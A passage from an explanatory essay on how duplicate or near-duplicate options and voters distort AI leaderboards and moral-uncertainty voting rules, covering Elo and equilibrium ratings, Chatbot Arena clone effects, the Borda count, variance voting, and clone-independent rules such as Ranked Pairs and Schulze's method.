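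1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

A lead of 100 points means a 64 per cent chance of winning. After each battle, A's rating changes by

*K* × (result − predicted chance),

where the result is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and *K* is a constant. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With *K* = 10, a favourite with a 100-point lead gains 3.6 points by winning and loses 6.4 by losing.

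Elo ratings depend on the order of the battles. The Arena later switched to fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the battles together, which removes this dependence. Unlike a plain count of wins, the fit also accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. But if every pair of models meets equally often, Bradley-Terry ratings put the models in the same order as their average win rates, just as reward-model scores do for answers.

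### A second version of a model

Suppose users prefer model A to B in 60 per cent of battles, A to C in 55 per cent, and B to C in 70 per cent. A wins 57.5 per cent of its battles on average and B wins 55 per cent, so A ranks first. The developer of C then adds a lightly fine-tuned second version that users can hardly tell from the original. With two versions of C on the leaderboard, A's average falls to 56.7 per cent and B's rises to 60 per cent. B now ranks first, although users still prefer A to B in 60 per cent of battles.

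A developer can also help its own model by leaving an older version on the board. Suppose B's developer adds B's predecessor to the three original models. B was trained to correct its predecessor's mistakes and beats it 80 per cent of the time, while A beats it 65 per cent. B's average is then 63.3 per cent and A's is 60. The predecessor helps B in the same way that the slower delete command helped the original plan.

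In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) broke down the ratings of 17 models by opponent and found that each of the top three gained most from comparisons with models in its own family. They speculate that developers choose which models to release partly by how well those models compare with earlier or smaller ones.

Showing some models more often than others can have much the same effect as adding clones, because an opponent that appears ten times as often influences the other models' ratings roughly as much as ten copies of it would. According to Singh and colleagues, some Google and OpenAI models took part in up to 34 per cent of a day's battles in early 2025, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3 per cent. The operators also stopped showing most older models. Singh and colleagues count 205 out of 243 public models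 that had almost disappeared from battles without notice, compared with 47 on the official list of retired models.

As with reward models, none of this would change the order if a single Bradley-Terry scale fitted every pair. The risk arises when models have different strengths, and is greatest when their ratings are close.

### Redundant prompts

Prompts can distort a leaderboard too. Liu and colleagues tested this on arena-hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that separate strong models well. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro compare the answers from every pair of the 17 models on every prompt eight times, four times with the answers in each order. Each comparison was scored from −1 for a clear loss to +1 for a clear win.

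They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. The chance of copying a prompt was proportional to exp(−10 × Gemini's average result on it), so a prompt averaging −0.5 was about 22,000 times as likely to be copied as one averaging +0.5.

Gemini ranked first before Liu and colleagues added extra prompts. With 250 added, it had dropped steeply in the Elo ranking, although no model's answers had changed. Under an alternative method they call equilibrium rating, it stayed first even with 500 extra prompts.

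They also tested near-copies by adding random noise of up to ±0.01 to the results on each copied prompt. The Elo ranking became steadily more skewed, while the equilibrium rankings changed only gradually with as many as 1,000 extra prompts. This is a mild test of near-redundancy, because the noise is tiny on a scale from −1 to +1 and a real paraphrase of a prompt could change the models' answers by much more.

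Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini 1.5 Pro's original first place may partly reflect a preference for its own answers, since it was both the judge and the target. Any such bias matters little when comparing the rating methods, because they used the same judgements.

Repeated prompts are duplicate voters rather than duplicate options, and Liu and colleagues concede that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of social choice theory. A rating that ignores them treats a thousand people's requests for help with Python the same as one developer's thousand copies of a single request.

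### How an equilibrium rating works

David Balduzzi and colleagues introduced the idea in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). They treat a test as a game in which one player chooses a model and wants it to score well, while the other chooses a prompt and wants the model to score badly.

Take three models and two prompts, one about code and one about writing. Each score is out of 100.

| Model | Code | Writing | Average | Average with three extra copies of the writing prompt |
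|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 50 | 65 | 56 |
| Y | 40 | 70 | 55 | 64 |
| Z | 50 | 55 | 52.5 | 54 |

The extra copies put Y ahead of X. To find the equilibrium ratings, we can start with a prompt player who always chooses writing. The model player responds with Y, so the prompt player does better to switch to code. The model player then switches to X, which makes writing the prompt player's better choice again, so no fixed pair of choices is stable.

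The players can reach a stable outcome if they choose at random. Suppose the prompt player picks code a third of the time and writing two-thirds of the time. X then averages 80/3 + 100/3 = 60, and Y averages 40/3 + 140/3 = 60. If the model player picks X and Y half the time each, the average score is 60 on either prompt. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so this is a *Nash equilibrium*. Each model's rating is its average score under the prompt player's mix of prompts, which is 60 for X, 60 for Y and 53.3 for Z.

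With four copies of the writing prompt, the prompt player still gives writing a total weight of two-thirds, now spread over the copies. All three ratings stay the same. Copying a model makes no difference either, because the copies share the weight of the original. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. If Rock is on the list twice, a plain average puts Paper first because it beats both versions, but in equilibrium every option still gets a rating of zero. (Maximal lotteries, a way of choosing among options at random, rest on the same kind of game.)

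The drawback is that the prompt player looks for the hardest prompt. Suppose someone adds a nearly impossible prompt to the test, and X scores 2, Y scores 3 and Z scores 5 on it. The prompt player now always chooses that prompt, so Z ranks first because of a two-point lead on a task that all three models fail. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of evaluation unsatisfying for the same reason.

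### Three players and many equilibria

Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by using three players. A "king" and a "rebel" each choose a model, and a third player chooses the prompt. The king gains when its model gives the better answer, and the rebel gains when the king loses. If the rebel chooses the same model as the king, it gets the worst possible result. The prompt player gains when one answer is clearly better than the other, no matter which, so it gains nothing from a prompt that every model fails equally badly.

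A model's rating is the amount the king would gain, on average, by always choosing that model instead of following the equilibrium strategy. At an exact equilibrium the king can't gain by switching, so the highest possible rating is zero.

Games like this can have many equilibria with different ratings, much as driving on the left and on the right are both stable. Liu and colleagues found 80 equilibria on arena-hard in which no player randomises, and computed 128 others that involve randomising. They choose one by starting from a spread-out mixture of choices and gradually letting the players respond more sharply to their payoffs until the process reaches an equilibrium.

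The starting mixture must account for copies. If a player has one version of action A and nine of action B, an even spread over the list gives B 90 per cent of the weight, which can lead to a different equilibrium. Liu and colleagues instead start with half the weight on each group of identical actions. When they used an even spread over the list, adding copies could change the rankings.

Their method recognises copies by comparing payoffs, treating two prompts as less similar the more their payoffs differ. With the settings they report, the noise in the near-copy test would make a typical near-copy count as almost entirely distinct. Recognising near-copies therefore probably did little to keep the rankings stable in that test. The stability may have come from the game itself, because a player can shift weight away from superfluous prompts.

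*Deviation Ratings* removes the need to choose an equilibrium. Imagine a coordinator who draws a king, a rebel and a prompt together from a published list of probabilities. The list is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no player could do better on average by ignoring the coordinator and always making the same choice. The gain from always choosing *m* is

Σ over combinations of (probability of the combination) × (payoff after switching to *m* − original payoff).

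Marris and colleagues look for the probabilities that minimize the largest of these gains across all players and choices. They fix any gain that cannot go lower, repeat the process for the remaining choices, and use the resulting gains as the ratings. Several lists of probabilities may be equally good, but they all give the same ratings.

A copy of a model always has the same gain as the original, so adding it only repeats a condition that the solution already meets. Marris and colleagues prove that adding exact copies does not change the ratings, for any number of players and any payoffs. They say no earlier method achieved this. Each step is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. If one model does at least as well as another in every situation, its rating is at least as high.

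### What equilibrium ratings cost

Ties at the top are common. Marris and colleagues applied their method to LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, and four models shared first place: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Each had its own strengths, such as generating code for Claude and summarising for Gemini. On arena-hard, Liu and colleagues' correlated version ranked three models joint first, although their Nash version separated them.

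A four-way tie is a fair summary if no model is better at everything, but a company that needs one model still has to choose. It would probably do better to weight the tasks by how often its staff perform them, information that equilibrium ratings leave out. In the example with X and Y, code gets a third of the weight because of how the models score, regardless of how many users want code.

The methods also need a result for every pair of models on every prompt. For the arena-hard test, this meant 544,000 judgements (500 prompts × 136 pairs × 8 judgements each). Chatbot Arena has only one pair of answers for each prompt, so Marris and colleagues could not apply their method to its battles directly. Liu and colleagues say their approach can handle tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models on ordinary hardware, but would be difficult to scale further.

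Equilibrium ratings are also less transparent than averages, which anyone can check by adding up the results. A small group of prompts that separate the strongest models can determine most of an equilibrium rating, and a developer would have to solve the game to find out which prompts they are. Somebody must also choose the prompt player's objective. Rewarding difficulty can put Z first, while rewarding clear differences favours prompts on which top models differ, whether or not users care about those prompts.

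These drawbacks are easiest to justify when developers train models to climb the leaderboard. Liu and colleagues simulated this with artificial models and prompts, adding a new top-rated model at each step. Under Elo, successive models specialised in whichever skill was most common among the initial prompts. Adding new prompts that separated the models well made the specialisation worse. Under equilibrium ratings, the models improved across a wider range of skills. The simulation represented skills as independent numbers, so it shows how leaderboards can shape models, but not how strongly they have shaped real ones.

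### Where the voting rules agree

On many benchmarks, the choice of rule makes little difference. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, compared 72 ranking methods on four mathematics competitions with 30 questions each. Twenty models answered every question 80 times. The researchers used *Kendall's tau*, a correlation between rankings, to measure agreement.

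The methods' average agreement with a ranking by accuracy ranged from 0.93 to 0.95 across competitions. With 20 models and no ties, a value of 0.94 means that two rankings order about six of the 190 pairs differently. Between 19 and 34 methods gave exactly the same order as accuracy.

The next table gives each rule's average agreement with all the other methods.

| Rule | AIME 2024 | BrUMO 2025 | All four competitions pooled |
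|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.941 | 0.954 | 0.962 |
| Borda count | 0.918 | 0.940 | 0.956 |
| Copeland's rule | 0.911 | 0.938 | 0.960 |

On the pooled results, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule had the same average as Copeland's rule, and Kemeny-Young gave the same order as accuracy. The main outliers were versions of minimax, which picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. On AIME 2024, the agreement between minimax and accuracy was as low as 0.68, or about 30 reversed pairs.

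Some of the agreement is automatic. If each model has one attempt at each question and a tie counts as half a win, A's win rate against B is

½ + (accuracy of A − accuracy of B) / 2.

A model with 60 per cent accuracy therefore always has a 55 per cent win rate against one with 50 per cent accuracy, whichever questions they solve. Average win rates always rank the models by accuracy, and adding copies of a model can't change that order.

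The Borda count can order models differently than accuracy does when models are ranked on each question by how many of 80 attempts they solved. A model with 61 successes then gets the same credit for beating one with 60 as for beating one with 10, and near-duplicate models can again affect the ranking.

Dropping ties can also change the ranking. Hariri and colleagues construct an example with eight questions in which model P solves six, Q solves five and R solves two. P beats Q by 3 questions to 2 and R by 6 to 2, while Q beats R by 3 to 0 with five ties. If the Bradley-Terry model uses only the questions on which two models differ, it ranks Q above P, largely because Q never loses to R. Repeating the eight questions any number of times doesn't change this result.

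Random variation mattered more than the choice between most rules. With one attempt per question instead of 80, even the best methods averaged only 0.78 to 0.86 agreement with the full accuracy ranking on individual competitions.

The study doesn't directly test the effect of clones. Its 20 models include OpenAI's gpt-oss at three levels of reasoning effort, and two of these had almost the same accuracy on AIME 2024. Hariri and colleagues repeated the analysis with smaller groups of models, but compared each result with a reference ranking of the same group. A better test would be to remove one version of gpt-oss and check whether any other models changed places. Rankings based on open-ended battles are likely to be more vulnerable to clones than those based on mathematics, because they depend on users' tastes and have no accuracy score to keep the order stable.

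### Testing many variants and publishing the best

A developer can also raise its position by testing several versions of a model in private and publishing only the one with the highest score. Singh and colleagues found 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March. They say only some companies appeared to know this was possible. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

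This practice resembles cloning because it involves many similar models, but it inflates the published score through selection. Each score depends partly on luck because it comes from a limited number of battles. The highest of several scores is therefore too high on average, as with the ten versions of the delete plan. This bias exists even if the rejected versions never enter the public ranking.

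Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling the operators. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 20 points. If these are 95 per cent intervals, a gap of 17 points is unsurprising, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage with versions that differed in quality, but their paper gives inconsistent results, with an advantage of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

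A lead of 17 points corresponds to winning 52 per cent of battles, which should matter little to someone choosing a model but may matter much more to a company that wants to announce first place.

More battles reduce the part of the bias that comes from luck, and scoring the chosen version again on fresh battles removes it. Neither step corrects a clone effect, which remains even with unlimited data. A rating that clones don't affect still doesn't correct for selective publication.

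Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing the score of every version a company tests, and limiting how many it can test at once, for example to three. Publishing every score would end the selective reporting, but it could also put dozens of near-clones on the leaderboard. The operators would then need to exclude those versions when calculating the other models' ratings, or limit the total weight of each model family.

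## Moral theories as voters

Besides AI models, people and test prompts, the voters can be moral theories. Someone unsure whether utilitarianism or a theory of individual rights is correct still has to act. One way to decide is to rank the possible actions under each theory and count each ranking as a vote, weighted by the person's *credence* in the theory, the probability they give to its being true.

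In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue for using the Borda count to combine the rankings of moral theories that only put actions in order. Where possible, they prefer to average how strongly each theory supports an action, but that requires a common scale, and some theories have no scale at all. On their reading of Kant, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but his theory doesn't determine which gap is larger.

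An option's score is

Σ over theories (credence in the theory) × (number of options it ranks below *x* − number it ranks above *x*).

Without ties, this puts options in the same order as the Borda count with weighted voters.

### Why not follow the most probable theory?

In one of the book's examples, a judge named Julia is very confident that a defendant is innocent. If she acquits him today, a crowd will riot and several people will die. A retrial would delay the acquittal and make a riot much less likely.

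| Credence | Theory | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Utilitarianism | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| 34% | Common-sense morality | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| 31% | Deontology | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

If Julia follows the theory she finds most probable, she convicts an innocent man, although she has 65 per cent credence in theories that rank conviction last. Every theory ranks the retrial first or second, and it wins under the Borda rule with a score of 0.68, compared with −0.08 for acquittal and −0.60 for conviction.

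Following the most probable theory also makes the result depend on how finely Julia divides theories. Suppose she has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which requires killing one person to save ten, and 40 per cent in a theory that forbids it. She then learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions and gives each 30 per cent. The theory that forbids killing is now the most probable, so she must now refuse to kill.

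The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman replied that two versions of a theory count as one if a person is certain they will never disagree about what to do. MacAskill and colleagues answer with the example of a person who has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. The 98 versions disagree only in very rare cases, but they still count separately, so she would have to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 oppose it.

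The Borda rule avoids this problem. Two versions of a theory with 30 per cent credence each and the same ranking add exactly as much to every score as one theory with 60 per cent. Weighting by credence therefore keeps duplicate voters from gaining extra influence, whereas the developer of a panel of AI models has to correct for duplicates by hand.

### Why not use a rule with independence of clones?

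MacAskill and colleagues also reject instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule, the three rules described earlier that exact clones cannot distort. They object to instant runoff because moving an option up on a ballot can make it lose. They reject the other two for violating a condition they call *Updating Consistency*, which requires that raising the credence in a theory not make the result worse by that theory's standard.

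In their example, a commander must get aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction, bomb an ammunition factory, or go in with light or heavy arms.

| Weight | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Hospital | Factory | Light arms | Heavy arms |
| 3 | Heavy arms | Hospital | Factory | Light arms |
| 3 | Heavy arms | Hospital | Light arms | Factory |
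| 4 | Factory | Light arms | Heavy arms | Hospital |
| 1 | Light arms | Heavy arms | Factory | Hospital |

Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule both pick heavy arms. The commander then hears new arguments for the theory in the bottom row and raises its weight from 1 to 5. Both rules switch to bombing the factory, which that theory ranks below heavy arms. The Borda winner changes from bombing the hospital to heavy arms, which the theory ranks higher. (A footnote in the book uses a weight of 4 for the new Borda scores, which swaps second and third place but doesn't change the winner.) Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can fail as Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule do here.

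This is a drawback for an agent that revises its moral views as it learns. Tactical voting, the usual complaint against the Borda count, matters much less when the voters are moral theories, because the agent supplies each theory's ranking and would only deceive itself by misstating one.

Other rules that give a fixed number of points for each position also satisfy Updating Consistency. To single out the Borda rule, the book adds a condition that all options should tie if, for every pair, the agent thinks each option is equally likely to be better. This condition is open to doubt. Suppose Julia splits her credence equally between a theory that ranks the options convict, retrial, acquit and one that ranks them in reverse. All three would tie, although the retrial is the only option that neither theory ranks last. MacAskill and colleagues reply that preferring the retrial would be a form of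 risk aversion, and that their approach is neutral about risk elsewhere.

### Two ways to flip a switch

The book's answer to the clone problem starts from an example by the philosopher Graham Oddie. A runaway train is about to kill five people. Sophie can do nothing, flip a switch so that the train kills one person on another track, or push a large man in front of it. She has 40 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which ranks flipping first, pushing second and doing nothing last. She has 30 per cent credence in each of two Kantian theories that rank doing nothing first. One of them ranks flipping above pushing, and the other ranks the two equally.

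| | Do nothing | Flip the switch | Push the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| One way to flip the switch | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.90 |
| Two ways, left or right | 0.60 | 0.50 each | −1.60 |

Flipping the switch wins until Sophie notices that she can flip it to the left or to the right, which makes it two options. Every theory ranks these two equally, so neither adds to the other's score. The extra option raises the score of doing nothing by 0.2, because theories with 60 per cent of her credence rank doing nothing above it and theories with 40 per cent rank doing nothing below it.

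MacAskill and colleagues call this result bizarre. They propose giving each option a size, with the sizes adding up to one. An option's score under a theory is then the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. When an option is split into several, the new options share its size. The weights that Procaccia and colleagues use in reward training serve a similar purpose.

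If each action has a size of one third, flipping scores 0.17, doing nothing 0.13 and pushing −0.30. These scores stay the same if flipping is split into flipping to the left and flipping to the right, whether the two have a sixth each or share the third unequally. Sizes also let the rule handle infinitely many options, since their sizes can add up to a finite total.

### Sizes and the slower delete command

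Both of the book's tests of this remedy use copies that every theory ranks as equally good. The calculation below, which is not in the book, applies sizes to the server example, where every voter ranks the slower delete command (B2) directly below the original (B).

Suppose five equally probable theories take the place of the five models. Three rank A, B, B2 and two rank B, B2, A. Asking the owner (A) has size ½, and the two versions of deletion have ¼ each. Counting each theory as one vote, the scores are:

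- A: 3 × ½ − 2 × ½ = 0.5
- B: 3 × (¼ − ½) + 2 × (¼ + ½) = 0.75
- B2: 3 × (−¾) + 2 × (½ − ¼) = −1.75

Deleting the files still wins. With only A and B on the list, at size ½ each, A scored 0.5 and B scored −0.5. The average of B and B2 is still −0.5, because B2 loses whatever B gains by beating it. But the rule chooses a single option, and B gains 1.25 points.

If all five theories rank B and B2 equally, both score −0.5 and A wins with 0.5. Using sizes and ties together therefore restores the original result, although ties alone failed in Sophie's case and sizes alone fail here.

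Sizes do limit the damage. Let *p* be the share of the vote that prefers A to B, and *t* the total size of the copies ranked below B. If A has half of the total size, B overtakes it only when

*t* > 2*p* − 1.

The copies must share the other half with B, so *t* is always less than ½. Therefore, no number of copies can overturn a majority of three-quarters or more. Under the plain Borda count, four copies were enough to overturn a majority of four to one.

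It can be hard to get the theories to rank copies equally, because a utilitarian has a reason to rank the slower command lower even if it wastes only a few seconds. The agent could ignore small differences, but a ranking alone doesn't show which differences are small, so the agent has to look at the actions themselves. Once it has decided that B2 is a version of B, it can also compare whole plans by their average score, weighted by size, and choose a version afterwards. This method gives asking a score of 0.5 and deleting a score of −0.5 without requiring any ties.

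### Choosing the sizes

Sizes can change the winner even when no option has a copy. In Sophie's case, flipping the switch beats doing nothing only if pushing the man has a size of more than two-sevenths. Flipping therefore comes out ahead if pushing has a size of one third, but if pushing has a fifth and the other two actions have two-fifths each, doing nothing wins by 0.12 to 0.06. MacAskill and colleagues note that unequal sizes would make no difference to their argument, and splitting an action would indeed still be harmless. But whether Sophie should let five people die can depend on the size of an action that is never close to winning.

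No obvious fact would make one size correct. Sophie could push the man with one hand or two, from several places on the bridge, and these differences don't matter morally. Giving each distinct action the same size seems fair, but it requires deciding which actions are distinct, and sizes were supposed to solve that problem.

MacAskill and colleagues also consider assigning sizes to every conceivable action, not only those available now. An action's score would then stay the same when another action became unavailable. But nobody could work out the scores, because that would require knowing how much of the space of all possible actions each theory ranks above or below the action being scored. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to count only the available actions. They accept that the choice between two job applicants can then change when a third withdraws, and say that a reader who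 finds this unacceptable could reasonably prefer to count all conceivable actions.

### Theories that supply numbers

Some theories do measure how much better one action is than another, but on scales that nobody can convert into each other. For these, MacAskill and colleagues propose *variance voting*. The agent subtracts each theory's average value from the values it assigns to actions, divides by the standard deviation of those values, and adds up the results for each action, weighted by credence in each theory. This is meant to give equally probable theories equal influence.

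Copies affect this method as well, because they change the spread of a theory's values. The book's example has two theories and four options.

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

Each theory has a variance of 54. Splitting D into two identical options raises the variance to 59.2 for theory 1 and 66.2 for theory 2, so theory 2 loses influence. Someone with 39 per cent credence in theory 1 and 61 per cent in theory 2 should choose D before the split and A after it.

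Assigning sizes to options fixes variance voting more thoroughly than the Borda rule. If the two versions of D share its size, the averages and variances return to their original values. If one version is very slightly worse than the other, these figures and every option's score barely change. Under the Borda rule, even a trivial difference moves an option down a whole place, whereas a theory's numerical scale can show how small the difference is.

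An earlier proposal by Ted Lockhart handles exact copies of options without using sizes. It rescales each theory's values for the available options so that every theory has the same highest value and the same lowest value. Adding a copy of an option changes neither. But the method gives too much power to theories that put every action at one of two extremes. In the book's example, someone has 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs up to saving ten billion lives. If the rescaling covers all possible decisions, a lie becomes as bad as forcing ten billion people to live in agony, so she may not lie to a murderer to save her family.

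### Other objections and other rules

The Borda rule treats every step in a ranking as equally large. Maskin defends this by arguing that rankings are evidence of how strong a preference is, but his defence doesn't work for a theory like Kant's, which (as the book reads it) has no strengths of preference. By counting steps in such a theory's ranking, the rule seems to treat a mere order as a numerical scale. MacAskill and colleagues rest their case on Updating Consistency and their other conditions, which don't mention strength, so the objection is strongest for someone who already doubts those conditions.

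In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson raises a different objection. He argues that following the most probable theory can lead to a series of choices that every theory ranks below the opposite choices, and he extends the criticism to the Borda rule and variance voting. In a constructed example, an agent has equal credence in three theories and faces three separate offers. Each offer gains one point according to two of the theories and loses three points according to the third, which is a different theory each time. With only two options, accept or refuse, the Borda rule and variance voting both follow the majority. The agent therefore accepts all three offers and ends up one point worse off according to every theory. An agent that looks ahead and ranks whole series of choices avoids this, because every theory ranks refusing all three above accepting all three.

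*Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (Nehring, 2018) keeps the Borda count's head-to-head comparisons but weights each opponent by the share of voters who rank it first. In the server example the weights are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and zero for B2, so beating B2, the slower command, adds nothing to B's score. A wins by 0.08 to −0.12, and no one has to recognise the copy or choose its size. *Impartial Ordinalism* (Nehring, 2023) lists moral uncertainty as a possible application of this kind of work.

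The protection is incomplete when some voters rank the copy first. Suppose 55 per cent of the credence goes to the order A, B, B2, 20 per cent to B, B2, A and 25 per cent to B2, B, A. The copy, B2, now has a weight of 0.25, and B beats it by 75 to 25. B wins with a score of 0.07 to A's 0.045, although a majority of the credence ranks A above both B and B2. The weights also change with the credences, so the argument that the Borda rule satisfies Updating Consistency doesn't apply here.

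Under approval voting, each theory would approve every action it permits and no others. A theory that permits deleting the files presumably permits both commands, and adding the second command takes no approvals from asking the owner. Approval voting also suits theories that can't compare every pair of actions. But it ignores the difference between a theory's second choice and its last if the theory forbids both.

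In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. Their preferred version uses proportional chances voting, in which a proposal's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If the delegates in the server example vote for their favourites, deletion has a 40 per cent chance of winning, whether its supporters all vote for one command or split their votes between two.

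### Principles as voters in AI training

Conitzer and colleagues sketch how an AI system could use principles as voters. People would rank possible answers and justify their rankings by how well each answer satisfies principles from a fixed menu. The system would learn to rate answers by each principle separately and to combine the ratings. When it later had to choose an answer, it would treat the principles as voters. People could choose the menu in an earlier vote.

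Because each principle is used to rate answers on a scale, a paraphrased answer would get almost the same ratings as the original and do little harm under a simple weighted average. Duplicates in the list of principles are a different risk. When a moral theory is split into variants, its credence is split among them, but a list of principles need not have any weights. In one stage of constitutional AI, the training process repeatedly samples a written principle and has the model revise its answer to fit. If every entry is equally likely to be sampled, a principle listed in three wordings will shape about three times as many revisions as one listed once.

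In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) tested moral uncertainty more directly, using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They trained agents in small grid worlds based on trolley problems like Sophie's, with a separate reward function for each moral theory. They tried variance voting and a method called Nash voting, in which each theory has a limited budget of votes and a policy for casting them, learned in competition with the other theories. An agent that uses variance voting over a fixed list of moves has the same problem with copies. Two buttons that do the same thing can change how much influence each theory has, unless the designer gives them a shared size.

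## Rules that ignore exact clones, tested on near-clones

Giving copies a shared size keeps the Borda count but changes its input. A developer can instead replace the Borda count with a rule that ignores exact clones, such as instant runoff, Ranked Pairs or Schulze's rule. With these rules, nobody has to identify the copies first. It is harder to say how the rules behave when one or two voters rank another option between the copies, but this matters more in practice because two similar plans or answers are often not exact clones.

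*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) describes a 1969 referendum on the name of a newly merged Canadian city, in which two of the options were nearly identical. In opinion polls, most voters preferred "The Lakehead" to "Thunder Bay", but the ballot also offered "Lakehead". Thunder Bay won with 15,870 votes, against 15,302 for Lakehead and 8,377 for The Lakehead.

### Twelve voters and one copy

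Berker and colleagues compare rules on a profile of 12 voters. Options *a*₁ and *a*₂ are clones because no voter ranks *b* or *c* between them.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *b* | *c* |
| 2 | *a*₂ | *a*₁ | *b* | *c* |
| 4 | *b* | *c* | *a*₂ | *a*₁ |
| 3 | *c* | *a*₂ | *a*₁ | *b* |

Under plurality, *b* wins with four first places. If *a*₂ is removed, its two first places go to *a*₁, which then wins with five.

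Instant runoff elects *a*₁ with or without *a*₂. With all four options, *a*₂ drops out first and its two ballots pass to *a*₁. That leaves *a*₁ with five first places, *b* with four and *c* with three, the same counts as without *a*₂. Then *c* drops out and *a*₁ beats *b* by 8 to 4.

The Borda result changes when the copy, *a*₂, is added. Before that, *a*₁ and *b* tie at 13 points. Afterwards, *a*₂ wins alone with 22 points, ahead of *b* and *c* with 17 each and *a*₁ with 16.

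### Why exact clones make no difference

Under instant runoff, a group of clones splits the first places that the original would have had. When one clone drops out, each ballot counted for it passes to another clone, because no voter ranks an outsider between them. The group's total stays the same, and no outsider gains a vote. An outsider drops out while several clones remain only if it has fewer first places than each of them, and therefore fewer than the whole group. It would also have dropped out at that point against the original alone. Once a single clone is left, it has exactly the ballots that the original would have had.

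Ranked Pairs uses only head-to-head results. Each option outside a group of clones has the same result against every clone, so adding a clone repeats existing results and creates new contests only within the group. A contest within the group could affect outside options only by completing a cycle that leaves the group and returns to it. But that cycle would remain if the group were merged into one option, so the rule would have had to discard one of the results involving an outside option anyway.

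In the 12-voter profile, *b* beats *c* by 9 to 3, both clones beat *b* by 8 to 4, and *c* beats both clones by 7 to 5. Ranked Pairs discards the 7-to-5 results, with or without the copy, and a clone wins. The copy creates ties because *c* now has two victories of the same size. Zavist and Tideman found that ties could make the original version of Ranked Pairs fail, and they fixed this by letting one chosen voter's ballot break them.

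Schulze proves that, under his own rule, copying an option leaves the strength of every chain comparison unchanged. Any chain that ran through the original can run through a copy with the same strength. Conversely, if a chain passes through several clones, we can replace everything from the first clone to the last with the original. A chain is as strong as its weakest victory, so removing links never weakens it. Copies therefore can't create a stronger chain between two options outside the group of clones, or between an outside option and the group, than the one that already existed.

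### Picking the right clone

Independence of clones doesn't determine which clone should win. In the 12-voter profile, instant runoff elects *a*₁, although nine voters prefer *a*₂. Suppose both plans delete the log files, but *a*₂ makes a backup first. Instant runoff then selects the plan without a backup, although three-quarters of the panel prefer the plan with one. *a*₂ is eliminated in the first round because it has only two first places to *a*₁'s three. All seven voters who rank *b* or *c* first prefer *a*₂ to *a*₁, but *a*₂ is eliminated before any of their ballots can transfer to it.

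*Composition consistency*, a condition that Laffond and others introduced in 1996, excludes this. It requires a rule to give the same result in a single vote as in a two-stage vote, where we first apply the rule to groups of clones as if each group were one option, and then to the members of the winning group. This must hold however we divide the options into clone groups. Berker and colleagues prove that any composition-consistent rule is also independent of clones. A panel using such a rule can vote on plans first and settle the details later without changing the outcome.

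Instant runoff fails the test here. In the two-stage vote, the group of *a*₁ and *a*₂ wins the first stage and *a*₂ beats *a*₁ by 9 to 3 in the second, but *a*₁ wins the direct count.

Schulze's rule picks *a*₂ on this profile, but it fails on another, with 15 voters. Two clones, *b* and *c*, each beat *a* by 11 to 4, *a* beats *d* by 10 to 5, and *d* beats each clone by 9 to 6. Between the clones, *b* beats *c* by 8 to 7. The two-stage vote elects *b*, but the direct count gives a tie between *b* and *c*. The strongest chain from each clone to the other runs through *a* and *d* and has a weakest margin of three votes, so the one-vote margin between the clones has no effect.

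Ranked Pairs is composition-consistent if one fixed voter's ballot breaks the ties. It is the only one of the three rules that passes.

### Merging clones before the count

Berker and colleagues also describe a procedure that makes any rule composition-consistent, as long as the rule treats all options alike. A program finds every clone group, including groups within groups, and arranges them in a tree. It applies the rule to the groups at the top of the tree, moves into the winning group, applies the rule to the parts of that group, and continues until it reaches a single option. (If every ballot ranks the parts in one fixed order or its exact reverse, the program compares only the first two parts, because every other comparison would go the same way.)

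This fixes the Borda count for exact clones, including those in the disk and ten-voter examples. In the 12-voter profile, the merged group ties with *b* at 13 points, as *a*₁ did before its copy was added.

With *n* voters and *m* options, the running time is at most on the order of

*n* × *m*³ + *m* × (time to apply the rule to the largest set of parts it has to compare at once).

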